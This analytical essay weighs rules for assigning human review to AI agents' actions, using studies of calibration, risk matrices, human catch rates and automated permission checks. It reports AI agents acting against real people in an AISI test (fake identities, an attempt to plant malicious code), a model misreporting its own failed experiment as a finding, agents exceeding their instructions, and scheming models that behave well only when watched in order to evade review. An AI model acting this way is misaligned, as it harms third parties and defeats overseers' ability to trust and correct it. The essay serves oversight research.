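An error rate measured on one mix of work may not hold for another. Suppose an agent gets 5% of printed invoices wrong and 50% of handwritten ones. If a tenth of the invoices are handwritten, its overall error rate is 9.5%. If the company takes on new suppliers and the handwritten share rises to three tenths, the rate becomes 18.5%, although the agent is no worse at either kind. Statisticians call such a change in the mix *distribution shift*. The company can correct for it by measuring the error rate for each kind separately, provided it knows in advance which differences matter.

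Sometimes the mix of cases also changes the error rate on each case. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment in which radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, readers of the same scans had found 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the experiment, readers without AI found 81% of the cancers and cleared only 67% of the healthy women. With AI support, they found 75% and cleared 86%. Readers were much more likely to report cancer when it was common among the scans they read. The experiment tested people, so it isn't direct evidence of how an AI agent would respond. But it shows that a test with an unnatural share of hard cases can misstate error rates in normal use by a wide margin. Tests of AI models often contain many hard cases because easy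 ones provide little information.

The model being tested also changes. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's test of October 2026, and both had successors by 17 November. A company that began a 600-day test with either would have had a newer model available within weeks. The old model's record is some guide to the new one, but judging how good a guide takes more than a count of clean actions. An upgrade that improves average performance can still introduce a new kind of mistake.

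Evaluators have trouble keeping up with advances in AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### Asking the model

A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the actions it assigns 90% confidence turn out right. A company with a calibrated model could work out *p*, the chance of error, for each action from the model's confidence, and would need far less testing.

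The probabilities a neural network produces do not reliably match its accuracy. Raghu and colleagues could not use their algorithm's raw output as a probability and had to build a correction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a model from 2023. GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text, but matched it much less well after the later training that made it a useful assistant.

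*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes confident false answers to the way most tests are scored. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero, so guessing can only raise a model's score. The paper proposes announcing a confidence level *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If *t* is 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it does better to abstain unless it is more than 90% sure.

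Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures the share that it answers wrongly. Its post "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index" (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Another 2026 post, "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1", reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

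These differences matter for allocating review. When Gemini 4 Argon lacks a fact, it nearly always declines to answer, so a company can send those cases to a person. With GPT-6.2 Astra, well over half of such cases would look like ordinary answers. However, the figures come from factual questions, and an agent's mistakes often have little to do with missing facts. In Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An agent that has misunderstood its situation this badly has no basis for reporting low confidence.

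Mistakes like that are also hard for reviewers to count. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's uneven ability no longer shows up as simple errors or hallucinations, which makes the gaps harder to describe. If a company counts only obvious mistakes, its measured error rate could fall faster than the true one.

Calibration alone is not enough. If 6% of a model's code edits are wrong and it assigns 94% confidence to every edit, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for deciding which edits to check. To help with that, the scores have to be lower for wrong edits than for correct ones.

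### When a ranking is enough

Defenders of the error-rate rule can reply that it doesn't require exact probabilities. If the company can review 100 actions, it only has to know which 100 are most likely to be wrong.

Breast screening again provides good evidence. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes an AI system that scored 13,896 examinations from 1 to 10, in a sample with far more cancers than usual. About 16% of the examinations had the top score, and these included 80% of the 1,254 cancers. Radiologists can direct attention to these examinations without knowing what probability a score of 10 stands for. The ranking was weaker for interval cancers, where help would have been most valuable. Only 40% of them had the top score, compared with 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

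The reply also removes much of the problem with rare errors, as long as the company ignores harm. If emails go wrong 5% of the time, the company needs about 60 error-free infrastructure changes, not 60,000, to rank those changes below emails in error rate. The error-rate rule can therefore work with modest evidence, because it assigns no reviewers to the actions whose error rates are hardest to measure.

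Ranking actions by expected harm requires knowing the ratio between their error rates as well as the order. Suppose two actions have true error rates of 4% and 1%, and the model's scores put them at 20% and 10%, which is the right order. If an error in the first costs $1,000 and an error in the second costs $3,000, the true expected losses are $40 and $30, so the first deserves the review. Expected losses calculated from the scores are $200 and $300, so the reviewer would check the second instead. The ranking would still be correct if both estimates were too high by the same factor, but the first is five times too high and the second is ten times too high. For infrastructure and database changes, finding the ratio requires a good estimate of the very small error rate, so the company would again have to count tens of thousands of clean actions.

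The company also can't use a ranking to decide how many reviewers to employ, or whether the last review on the list is worth its cost. A ranking can't justify relaxing supervision after an upgrade either, because that decision requires a cut-off on the error rate itself.

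## How well can worst-case harm be ranked?

A company that follows the consequence rule does not have to wait for thousands of error-free actions, because the rule does not use *p*. The company only needs to estimate *L*, the worst plausible harm, accurately enough to rank actions. This is easy when the harms differ greatly in size. At the first company, a bad change to the live database could cost $5 million and a bad code edit $2,000. Even if the first figure were 2,000 times too high, the company would be right to review database changes first.

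Many harms are closer together than that, or nobody has put a figure on them. Organisations then often sort them into categories such as "minor" and "catastrophic", usually as part of a *risk matrix*, a table that turns a likelihood category and a severity category into a priority level. Critics have found several faults in these tables. Some come from combining the two categories, but others would remain if a company used severity alone.

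### How a risk matrix works

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the usual construction. One axis covers likelihood and the other severity, each axis has between three and eight bands, and each cell has a priority. Suppose the second company builds this matrix for its agents:

| Chance of error | Harm under $1,000 | $1,000 to $100,000 | Over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | Medium | High | High |
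| 0.01% to 1% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 0.01% | Low | Low | Medium |

Emails go wrong 5% of the time and each failure costs $100, so they rank as Medium in the matrix. Code edits (1%, $2,000), database changes (0.5%, $50,000) and infrastructure changes (0.001%, $5 million) also rank as Medium. All 1,400 actions therefore get the same priority, although their expected losses range from $5 to $250 per action, and the company can't use the matrix to choose 100 of them.

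The design does separate High from Low, because the expected loss is above $10 for every action in a High cell and below $10 for every action in a Low cell. But an action in a Medium cell can have almost any expected loss.

### Cox's criticisms

Typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) calls this problem poor resolution.

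A matrix can also put two hazards in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. The other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the one-ounce spill counts as negligible and the ten-pound spill as marginal or critical. The first leak is therefore rated a medium risk and the second a high one, although the first loses five times as much fuel.

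The same thing can happen at the second company. If code edits went wrong 1.1% of the time instead of 1%, they would move up to High, above database changes, even though their expected loss would be $22, compared with $250 for a database change.

Better cut-offs cannot remove the problem entirely. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains that hazards with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve when likelihood is plotted against severity. The matrix's cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curve has to cut across cells.

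Cox therefore set three conditions that a matrix could reasonably meet. Every hazard rated in the top category should be worse than every hazard rated in the bottom one. A small change in a hazard should not move it straight from bottom to top. Equal risks should, as far as possible, get equal ratings. For a 3×3 matrix with three colours and equal bands, only one colouring meets all three conditions. It gives the lowest priority to everything in the lowest likelihood band, however severe, because that band starts at zero and so includes hazards that carry almost no risk. A company that built its matrix this way would put infrastructure changes at the bottom of the list, although the consequence rule would put them at the top.

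Cox's most serious charge is that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when more severe hazards are less frequent. In the example, each axis has two bands, and a hazard is Medium if it is high on one axis and Low if it is high on neither. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, the bands divide at 0.5, and each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. Risk is frequency times severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 has a risk of 0.09 and is Medium, while a hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 has a risk of 0.14 and is Low. A coin toss would rank half of such pairs correctly, but the matrix ranks them all wrongly, because every Medium hazard has a risk of at most 0.125 and every Low hazard has a risk of at least 0.125.

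AI agents' actions may well follow this pattern. At both companies, the actions that could do the most harm go wrong least often, and most firms are more careful with a live database than with an email.

### A test on real infections

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked whether the problem appears in real data. They studied 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. They did not use drinking water, where matrices are common, because the link between monitoring data and illness is too complex. They used Canadian reports from 1987 to 1996 for the frequencies, which were mostly among blood donors, and assigned severities on a scale adapted from the UK's National Health Service. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81.

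The matrix put the real infections in the right order, at least between categories. Epstein-Barr virus, in the medium category, had a calculated risk of 90, and nothing in the low category exceeded 3. But risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000.

Vatanpour and colleagues found reversals only after they fitted a curve to the data and used it to invent four more hazards. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 on the same curve was rated low. So Cox's problem can occur with realistic numbers, but this test is weak evidence that it often does. The risk figures also depend on the researchers' own severity scores, which ranged from 10 to 100,000.

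### Scores and category boundaries

*Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (Journal of Petroleum Technology, 2014) summarises a paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel on how oil and gas engineers use risk matrices. The researchers examined 30 papers that each recommended matrices and demonstrated one. Most of these papers had coloured the cells inconsistently, so that some red cells carried less risk than some yellow ones. The researchers also found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

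In five of the 30 papers, a low score meant a worse risk, and in the rest a high score did. This choice can change the ranking. Suppose a company scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and multiplies the two. A near-certain but trivial hazard scores 5 × 1 = 5 and a middling one scores 3 × 3 = 9, so the middling one ranks as worse. If 1 is the worst score instead, the trivial hazard scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the middling one still scores 9, but the lower product is now worse, so the trivial hazard ranks first. According to Krisper, this happens because such scores only record an order, and multiplying them has no defined meaning.

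Small changes to the category boundaries could also change the ranking a great deal. Even a correct ranking would not be enough to decide where to spend money. Cox argues that the categories cannot support effective allocation of resources. Part of the reason, as the previous sections suggest, is that the value of a review also depends on its cost and on how often it catches the error, and the matrix includes neither.

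### The case for risk matrices

The risk consultant Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, accepts most of these findings but argues that they apply mainly to badly designed matrices used in isolation. Talbot says that hardly anyone uses a matrix with two bands per axis, and that competent assessors consult historical data, threat assessments and scenario models before they rate anything. Under the international standard ISO 31000, they decide how to spend money in a separate, later step. Talbot also argues that matrices are cheap, suit simple or urgent decisions, and help a group to discuss its risks, a benefit that critics have hardly studied. The article ends by promoting risk-assessment software, so Talbot has some stake in the answer.

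The design of a risk matrix affects how well people compare risks. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in total. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix got an average of 7.6 out of 18 risk comparisons right, and people who read a short text instead got 7.2, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, the researchers changed the scale labels from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 to show that each level was five times the one before. Average scores rose from 7.6 to 10.4.

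Better labels do not make people agree on a rating. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, found that assessors gave vastly different ratings to the same hazards of public leisure activities, even after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attribute the disagreement to differences in worldview and belief that people rarely state.

Vatanpour and colleagues also think that a matrix can start a useful discussion, but they warn against using its output as the decision. An allocation rule for 1,400 actions a day has to use it that way, because nobody can discuss each action. The company can instead hold the discussion in advance, when it sets a severity for each type of action. Talbot considers 20 risks workable in a 5×5 matrix and 200 too many, and the company could probably group its agents' work into 20 types.

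### Using severity alone

Ranking harms by severity alone avoids the faults that come from combining severity and likelihood scores. The order is the same whether 1 or 5 marks the worst severity. Moving a boundary can merge two tiers or split one, but it can't put a lesser harm above a greater one. A negative correlation between severity and likelihood also can't distort a ranking that ignores likelihood.

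These criticisms don't apply to the consequence rule because it doesn't try to rank expected loss. In the transfusion data, it would rank HIV and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease first, though each has a calculated risk of 0.1, and Epstein-Barr virus near the bottom, though its calculated risk is 90. Someone who cares about expected loss would do better to use the matrix for these data.

Another fault is that the top tier usually has no upper limit, so it includes very different harms. In one matrix that JPT describes, the highest category begins at $20 million, so a $20 million loss would get the same score as a $50 billion loss, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo oil spill. If 300 of a company's daily actions are in the top tier and reviewers can check only 100, the rule doesn't determine which 100 they should check. The company could choose the actions most likely to be wrong,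 but then it would need the error-rate estimates that the consequence rule was supposed to avoid.

Crowding may get worse over time. In *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, Smith (2009) found in industry data that people systematically rate consequences too high. People may find an unnecessary precaution easier to explain than a missed disaster. But a team that wants its agent to run without delays has a reason to rate the agent's actions as minor. Julian Talbot (2018) conceded that people with an agenda can produce misleading ratings.

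Severity ratings are also subjective. Cox argues that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. A single scale may also have to cover very different kinds of harm. Krisper cites a common engineering method whose 1-to-10 severity scale covers annoyances, failures of minor and major functions, and safety failures. A company ranking its agents' actions would similarly have to decide whether leaking 1,000 customers' addresses is worse than losing $100,000.

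Boundaries between tiers can also distort decisions. Sutherland and Protopopescu, in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, report that people prefer reductions that move a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people show this bias most. If the top tier starts at $1 million, a team might reduce one harm from $1.1 million to $900,000, which takes it out of the tier, before reducing another from $50 million to $5 million, which leaves it there.

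Companies can avoid much of this by estimating harm, even roughly, in money or people affected and ranking by the estimate. If they need tiers, each can cover a tenfold range, and they can add more at the top as needed. Losses of $20 million and $50 billion would then be three tiers apart.

### How bad is the worst case?

With AI agents, a company must first decide how far to follow the consequences of an error. A wrong code edit usually costs at most $2,000. But suppose one wrong edit in 100 takes customer services offline and costs $200,000, and one in 10,000 exposes customer records and costs $20 million. If an outcome counts as "plausible" only when it results from at least one wrong edit in 50, *L* is $2,000. If the threshold is one in 1,000, *L* is $200,000, and if it is one in 100,000, *L* is $20 million.

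Without a cut-off for how unlikely a scenario can be, someone can imagine almost any action leading to disaster, so all actions rank equally. The UK's National Risk Register, which Sutherland and colleagues took as their model, deals with this by rating "reasonable worst-case scenarios". A company can do the same if it uses one cut-off for every type of action. Otherwise, code edits could outrank database changes just because a more imaginative person rated them. But applying the cut-off requires the company to estimate likelihood. It no longer needs to know how likely an edit is to be wrong, but it does need some idea of how often a wrong edit leads to disaster, and it will have even fewer cases to learn from than it has for wrong edits in general.

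Harm also depends on context. Deleting a temporary copy of a file is harmless, but the same command can do serious harm if it deletes the only copy of something another team needs, as in the shared-storage test described earlier. A severity score based on a tool's name will therefore often be wrong. A better score would depend on which systems and data the action can reach, but that requires an accurate inventory of those systems, which many companies lack.

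### A setting that seemed safe

People can misjudge a whole setting in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did so in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation in which agents tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities.

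In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

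A test on a simulated network looks like low-severity work, so reviewers following a consequence rule based on the purpose of the work would have looked elsewhere. The test would have ranked much higher under a rule based on what the agents could reach, which was the whole internet. AISI's monitoring flagged the unusual traffic only after the agent had acted. AISI has since decided that evaluators must justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

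AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This complicates the earlier claim that a cut-off on harm requires the same number of reviews before and after an upgrade, because a new model may be able to do more damage with the same permissions. A company that follows the consequence rule therefore has to rescore its actions when it changes models, just as a company that follows the error-rate rule has to remeasure error rates.

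The 10 runs do not measure how often agents misbehave in general. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI does not yet know how far the agents believed the situation was fictional. But even one run is informative about severity, because a severity estimate concerns what could happen.

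The incident also shows how small actions can add up. Creating an account, sending a message and proposing a code change are ordinary actions for an agent, and none would rank high by itself, but together they formed an attack. Repetition can have a similar effect. At the first company, 900 wrong answers to customers at $200 each would cost $180,000, far more than any single code edit, but under the consequence rule, no one reviews customer replies.

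Vatanpour and colleagues cite the ISO standard's warning that users of risk matrices cannot add up low risks to find out how many make a medium one. If a company estimates harm in dollars instead, it can add up the estimates. It could then limit an agent's total possible harm per task or per day, and call in a reviewer when the agent reaches the limit.

### Can the action be undone?

Since severity is hard to score, a company might rank actions by whether it can reverse them. Reversibility is easier to observe. Engineers can make a practice change to a copy of the database, restore the old version, and time the restoration, without having to imagine every consequence of a bad change.

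Reversibility also helps with the timing of reviews. Reviewers have to see irreversible actions beforehand, but they can check cheaply reversible ones later.

Reversibility, however, is a rough measure of severity. The scale that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted puts irreversible health effects in its top tier along with death, but many irreversible actions, such as sending a routine email, are trivial. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible would be far too low for the first company, whose agents send 900 replies to customers a day. If the company reviewed irreversible actions first, those replies could take up all its reviewers' time.

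Reversible actions can also do great harm before anyone reverses them. Suppose a bad database change costs the company $10,000 an hour in lost orders and takes an hour to undo. If someone notices within two hours, the loss is $30,000. If nobody notices for a week, it is about $1.7 million. The company therefore needs to know how long it takes to detect errors as well as to repair them. It can measure both times in drills, and shortening either one reduces *L* without changing the agent.

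Some losses remain even after a successful repair. AISI and the software platform GitHub removed what the agent had left behind, but people had already read some of the messages. Restoring a database doesn't retrieve data that someone has already copied. An agent may also be able to delete the backups or logs that make its other actions reversible, so a company that relies on reversibility should rank those deletions highest, even if they cause no immediate harm.

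To build a workable ranking, the company could first separate the actions it has shown it can undo from those it can't. It could then rank the irreversible ones by how much money, data or access they involve, which would put a message to 100,000 customers well above a reply to one. It could rank the reversible ones by how much harm they would do before someone detected and repaired it. The company would still have to judge severity, but it could base more of that judgement on things its engineers can check.

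## How much does a human review catch?

Both ranking rules assume that a person reviewing the top-ranked actions will stop many of the bad ones. The 80% catch rate for the second company's reviewers was an invented figure. A database review that prevents $200 of loss at that rate would prevent only $34 at 13.6% and $12.50 at 5%. If a review costs $30, the company should stop doing these reviews if its reviewers catch only 5% of bad actions.

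The two lower rates come from an experiment on people supervising Claude Code.

### One dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve each action and made an automated check, called auto mode, the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the decision. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though the dangerous command never ran in either case.

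Testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Using both would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943.

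Anthropic's usage data support the same conclusion, though less decisively. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% were bad. Stronger evidence is that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. When Claude presents a plan, however, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, so 39% isn't a catch rate, but it shows that people will disagree with an agent when they can judge what it proposes. Users can judge a plan because they know what they want done, whereas they may not know what a line of shell code will do.

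There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general human catch rate. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result favoured a change it wanted to make. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, whereas an engineer whose database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

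Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Careful reviewers

People do better when checking is a larger part of the job, though not as well as they think. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal, and the researchers warned participants that code could pass the tests and still be wrong. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a company can't judge how good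 its reviews are by asking the reviewers.

In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did more than run the required tests, but often the extra work could not have exposed the defect. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but the longer time includes the repair.

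People who are careful in one kind of review may not be careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running commands or reading secret files, without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems reported doing this more often than others for six of the seven types of action. The data are self-reported, but they conflict with what defenders of the consequence rule might expect, which is that people take more care where failures do more harm.

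Some approval prompts lack the information that even a careful user needs to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### Too many reviews

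If catch rates fall as reviews pile up, a company can make itself less safe by reviewing more. Turan simulates this with 125 agent actions, having labelled each one as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best policy sends 64% of actions to the reviewer and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action is sent.

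This simulation had no human reviewers, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue. The Claude Code experiment supports the assumption that people get worse, but its testers started at 17%, not 100%.

Suppose the second company's staff already review all 100 database changes, which prevents $20,000 of loss a day, and the company asks them to check 100 emails as well. If the extra work lowers their catch rate from 80% to 78%, the email reviews prevent $390 of loss a day, but the database reviews prevent $500 less than before. Doubling the number of reviews therefore increases the company's losses by $110 a day, not counting the cost of the extra reviews.

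Both rules can cause this problem if the company uses a cut-off instead of a fixed number of reviews. At the first company, the cut-offs on error and on harm each required at least 400 reviews a day. Its staff have time for 100, and they may not be able to do even that many well.

Reviewers may also disagree about what to stop. Turan measured agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*, which compares how often several raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

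kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. If raters agree 70% of the time and would agree 40% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.5. Turan's three reviewers were AI models playing roles, so this wasn't a human trial either. They scored 0.52, which is usually called moderate agreement. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87. If a company's staff differ as much, its catch rate will depend on who is on shift and on whose judgement of what counts as a "bad" action it uses to measure that rate.

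### Rare errors

Fatigue affects both rules, but rarity is a particular problem for the consequence rule. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a larger gap in a baggage-screening game, where players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

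*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners too, and lists several remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering. However, *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that letting people correct their last response readily reduced misses, which suggests that some misses are hasty button presses rather than failures to see.

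Under the consequence rule, staff at the second company look for a bad infrastructure change that turns up about once in 1,000 days, which is far rarer than the targets in these experiments. Under the error-rate rule, they would see about five bad emails a day. Reading a proposed change is different from searching an image, so we can't assume the same percentages apply, but staff would probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

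Checking less when errors are rare can be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who weighs the time spent checking an AI's draft against the cost of a missed error. The best checking time is

*k* × ln(*q* / *q₀*), where *q₀* = *k* / (*M* − *R*)

Here *q* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *k* the average time needed to find an error, *M* the loss from missing it and *R* the work of repairing it, the last three measured in minutes. If *q* is below *q₀*, checking isn't worth the time. With *k* = 5, *M* = 600 and *R* = 10, the worker should check for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are wrong, which catches 92% of the errors, and for less than a minute if 1% are wrong, which catches 15%.

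In this model, higher stakes make up for rarity. If a missed error does ten times as much harm, the worker who gets bad drafts 1% of the time should again check for about 12 minutes. The consequence rule depends on reviewers behaving this way, and they may not. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but rarity affected performance more strongly than reward did.

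How much this weakens the consequence rule depends on the expected losses and the catch rates. At the first company, the expected loss is $5,000 for a database change and $75 for an invoice. Even if reviewers catch 80% of bad invoices, reviewing a database change prevents more loss as long as they catch more than 1.2% of the bad ones. At the second company, catching 5% of bad infrastructure changes would prevent $2.50 of loss per review, compared with $4 for reviewing an email, so the consequence rule would do worse than the error-rate rule.

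### Keeping reviewers able to catch things

A company can make bad actions less rare in review by planting fake ones. Airport screening systems already project fake weapons onto images of real bags. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped people find rare targets, but mainly those that resembled the planted ones. A company could add fake bad changes that cannot run to the review queue. It would also learn its catch rate, though it would learn less about failures that nobody had thought to imitate.

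Reviewers also need to keep the skills that reviewing depends on. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply the idea to AI agents in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They recommend rotating reviewers and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI. The paper relies largely on research into other kinds of automation, so the size of the effect for agents is unknown. If it is large, then each time the company follows the error-rate rule and relaxes supervision because the model has improved, its staff become a little worse at catching the errors that remain.

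### When automated review frees attention

An automated check saves human attention only if it raises few false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the original version of auto mode limited them. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, went ahead unchecked. Most other actions went to an AI model that first made a quick decision, erring towards blocking, and then reasoned at length about anything it had flagged. The model was given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations could not influence its decision.

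On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. At a company with 1,400 actions a day, the first stage alone would raise about 119 false alarms, more than its staff could review, and both together would raise about six. Even those six may not reach a person, because a blocked agent first looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

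The second stage also let more through. The full check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the check on requests that left the permitted scope unclear, and the check missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Many of these were file edits that it never examined. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure because the workload was different, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check. Still, a company shouldn't expect 89% when its instructions are vague.

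Giving a reviewer better evidence may help more than finding a better reviewer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that a routine command that clears out old build files in one project can delete the source code in another whose scripts define it differently. Their system runs each command in an isolated copy, reports the effects to an AI approver, and undoes the command if the approver blocks it. On one benchmark, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with this system, compared with at least 14.8% for six others. Human reviewers could presumably use such reports too. The system can't undo anything that leaves the copy, such as a sent email, so it cuts off outside network access.

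Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The first company could follow that advice by letting an automated check handle customer replies, invoices and code edits, and spending all 600 minutes of its reviewers' time on the 20 database changes. Reviewers would then have 30 minutes for each change, enough to run it on a copy and look at the result. But if the check also screens the database changes and stops 89% of the bad ones, only about a ninth as many will reach a reviewer, and those will be harder to recognise. The company could plant bad changes to test whether reviewers catch any of them in half an hour.

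## What happens to each rule if the model is scheming?

The calculations so far treat errors as accidents, which happen about as often whether or not anyone is checking. A scheming model chooses when to do harm, so the chance that its next action is bad depends partly on whether it expects someone to review that action.

### What a clean record is worth

A scheming model can lower the company's estimate of *p*, the chance of error, by behaving well. If the company follows the error-rate rule with a cut-off, the lower estimate directly leads to less supervision of the model.

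Suppose reviewers at the second company have checked 60,000 infrastructure changes and found nothing wrong. That rules out a careless schemer, because a model that sabotaged one change in 1,000 would have had almost no chance of a clean record. But a patient schemer, which waits until nobody is checking, would have the same record as an honest model of equal skill. If the company initially thought there was a 10% chance that its model was a patient schemer, it should still think so after 60,000 clean changes.

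The 3/*n* formula still gives a bound of 0.005%, but only for changes made under the same conditions, with a reviewer checking each one. The company wants to know what the model will do once the checking stops.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law and hides it. To an outsider, this trader looks as law-abiding as an honest one and more effective, so a company that promotes traders on their results would promote the dishonest one first.

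### Training a model not to scheme

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, carried out the study behind that comparison. They measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The tests covered 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built separately from the training tasks.

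| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
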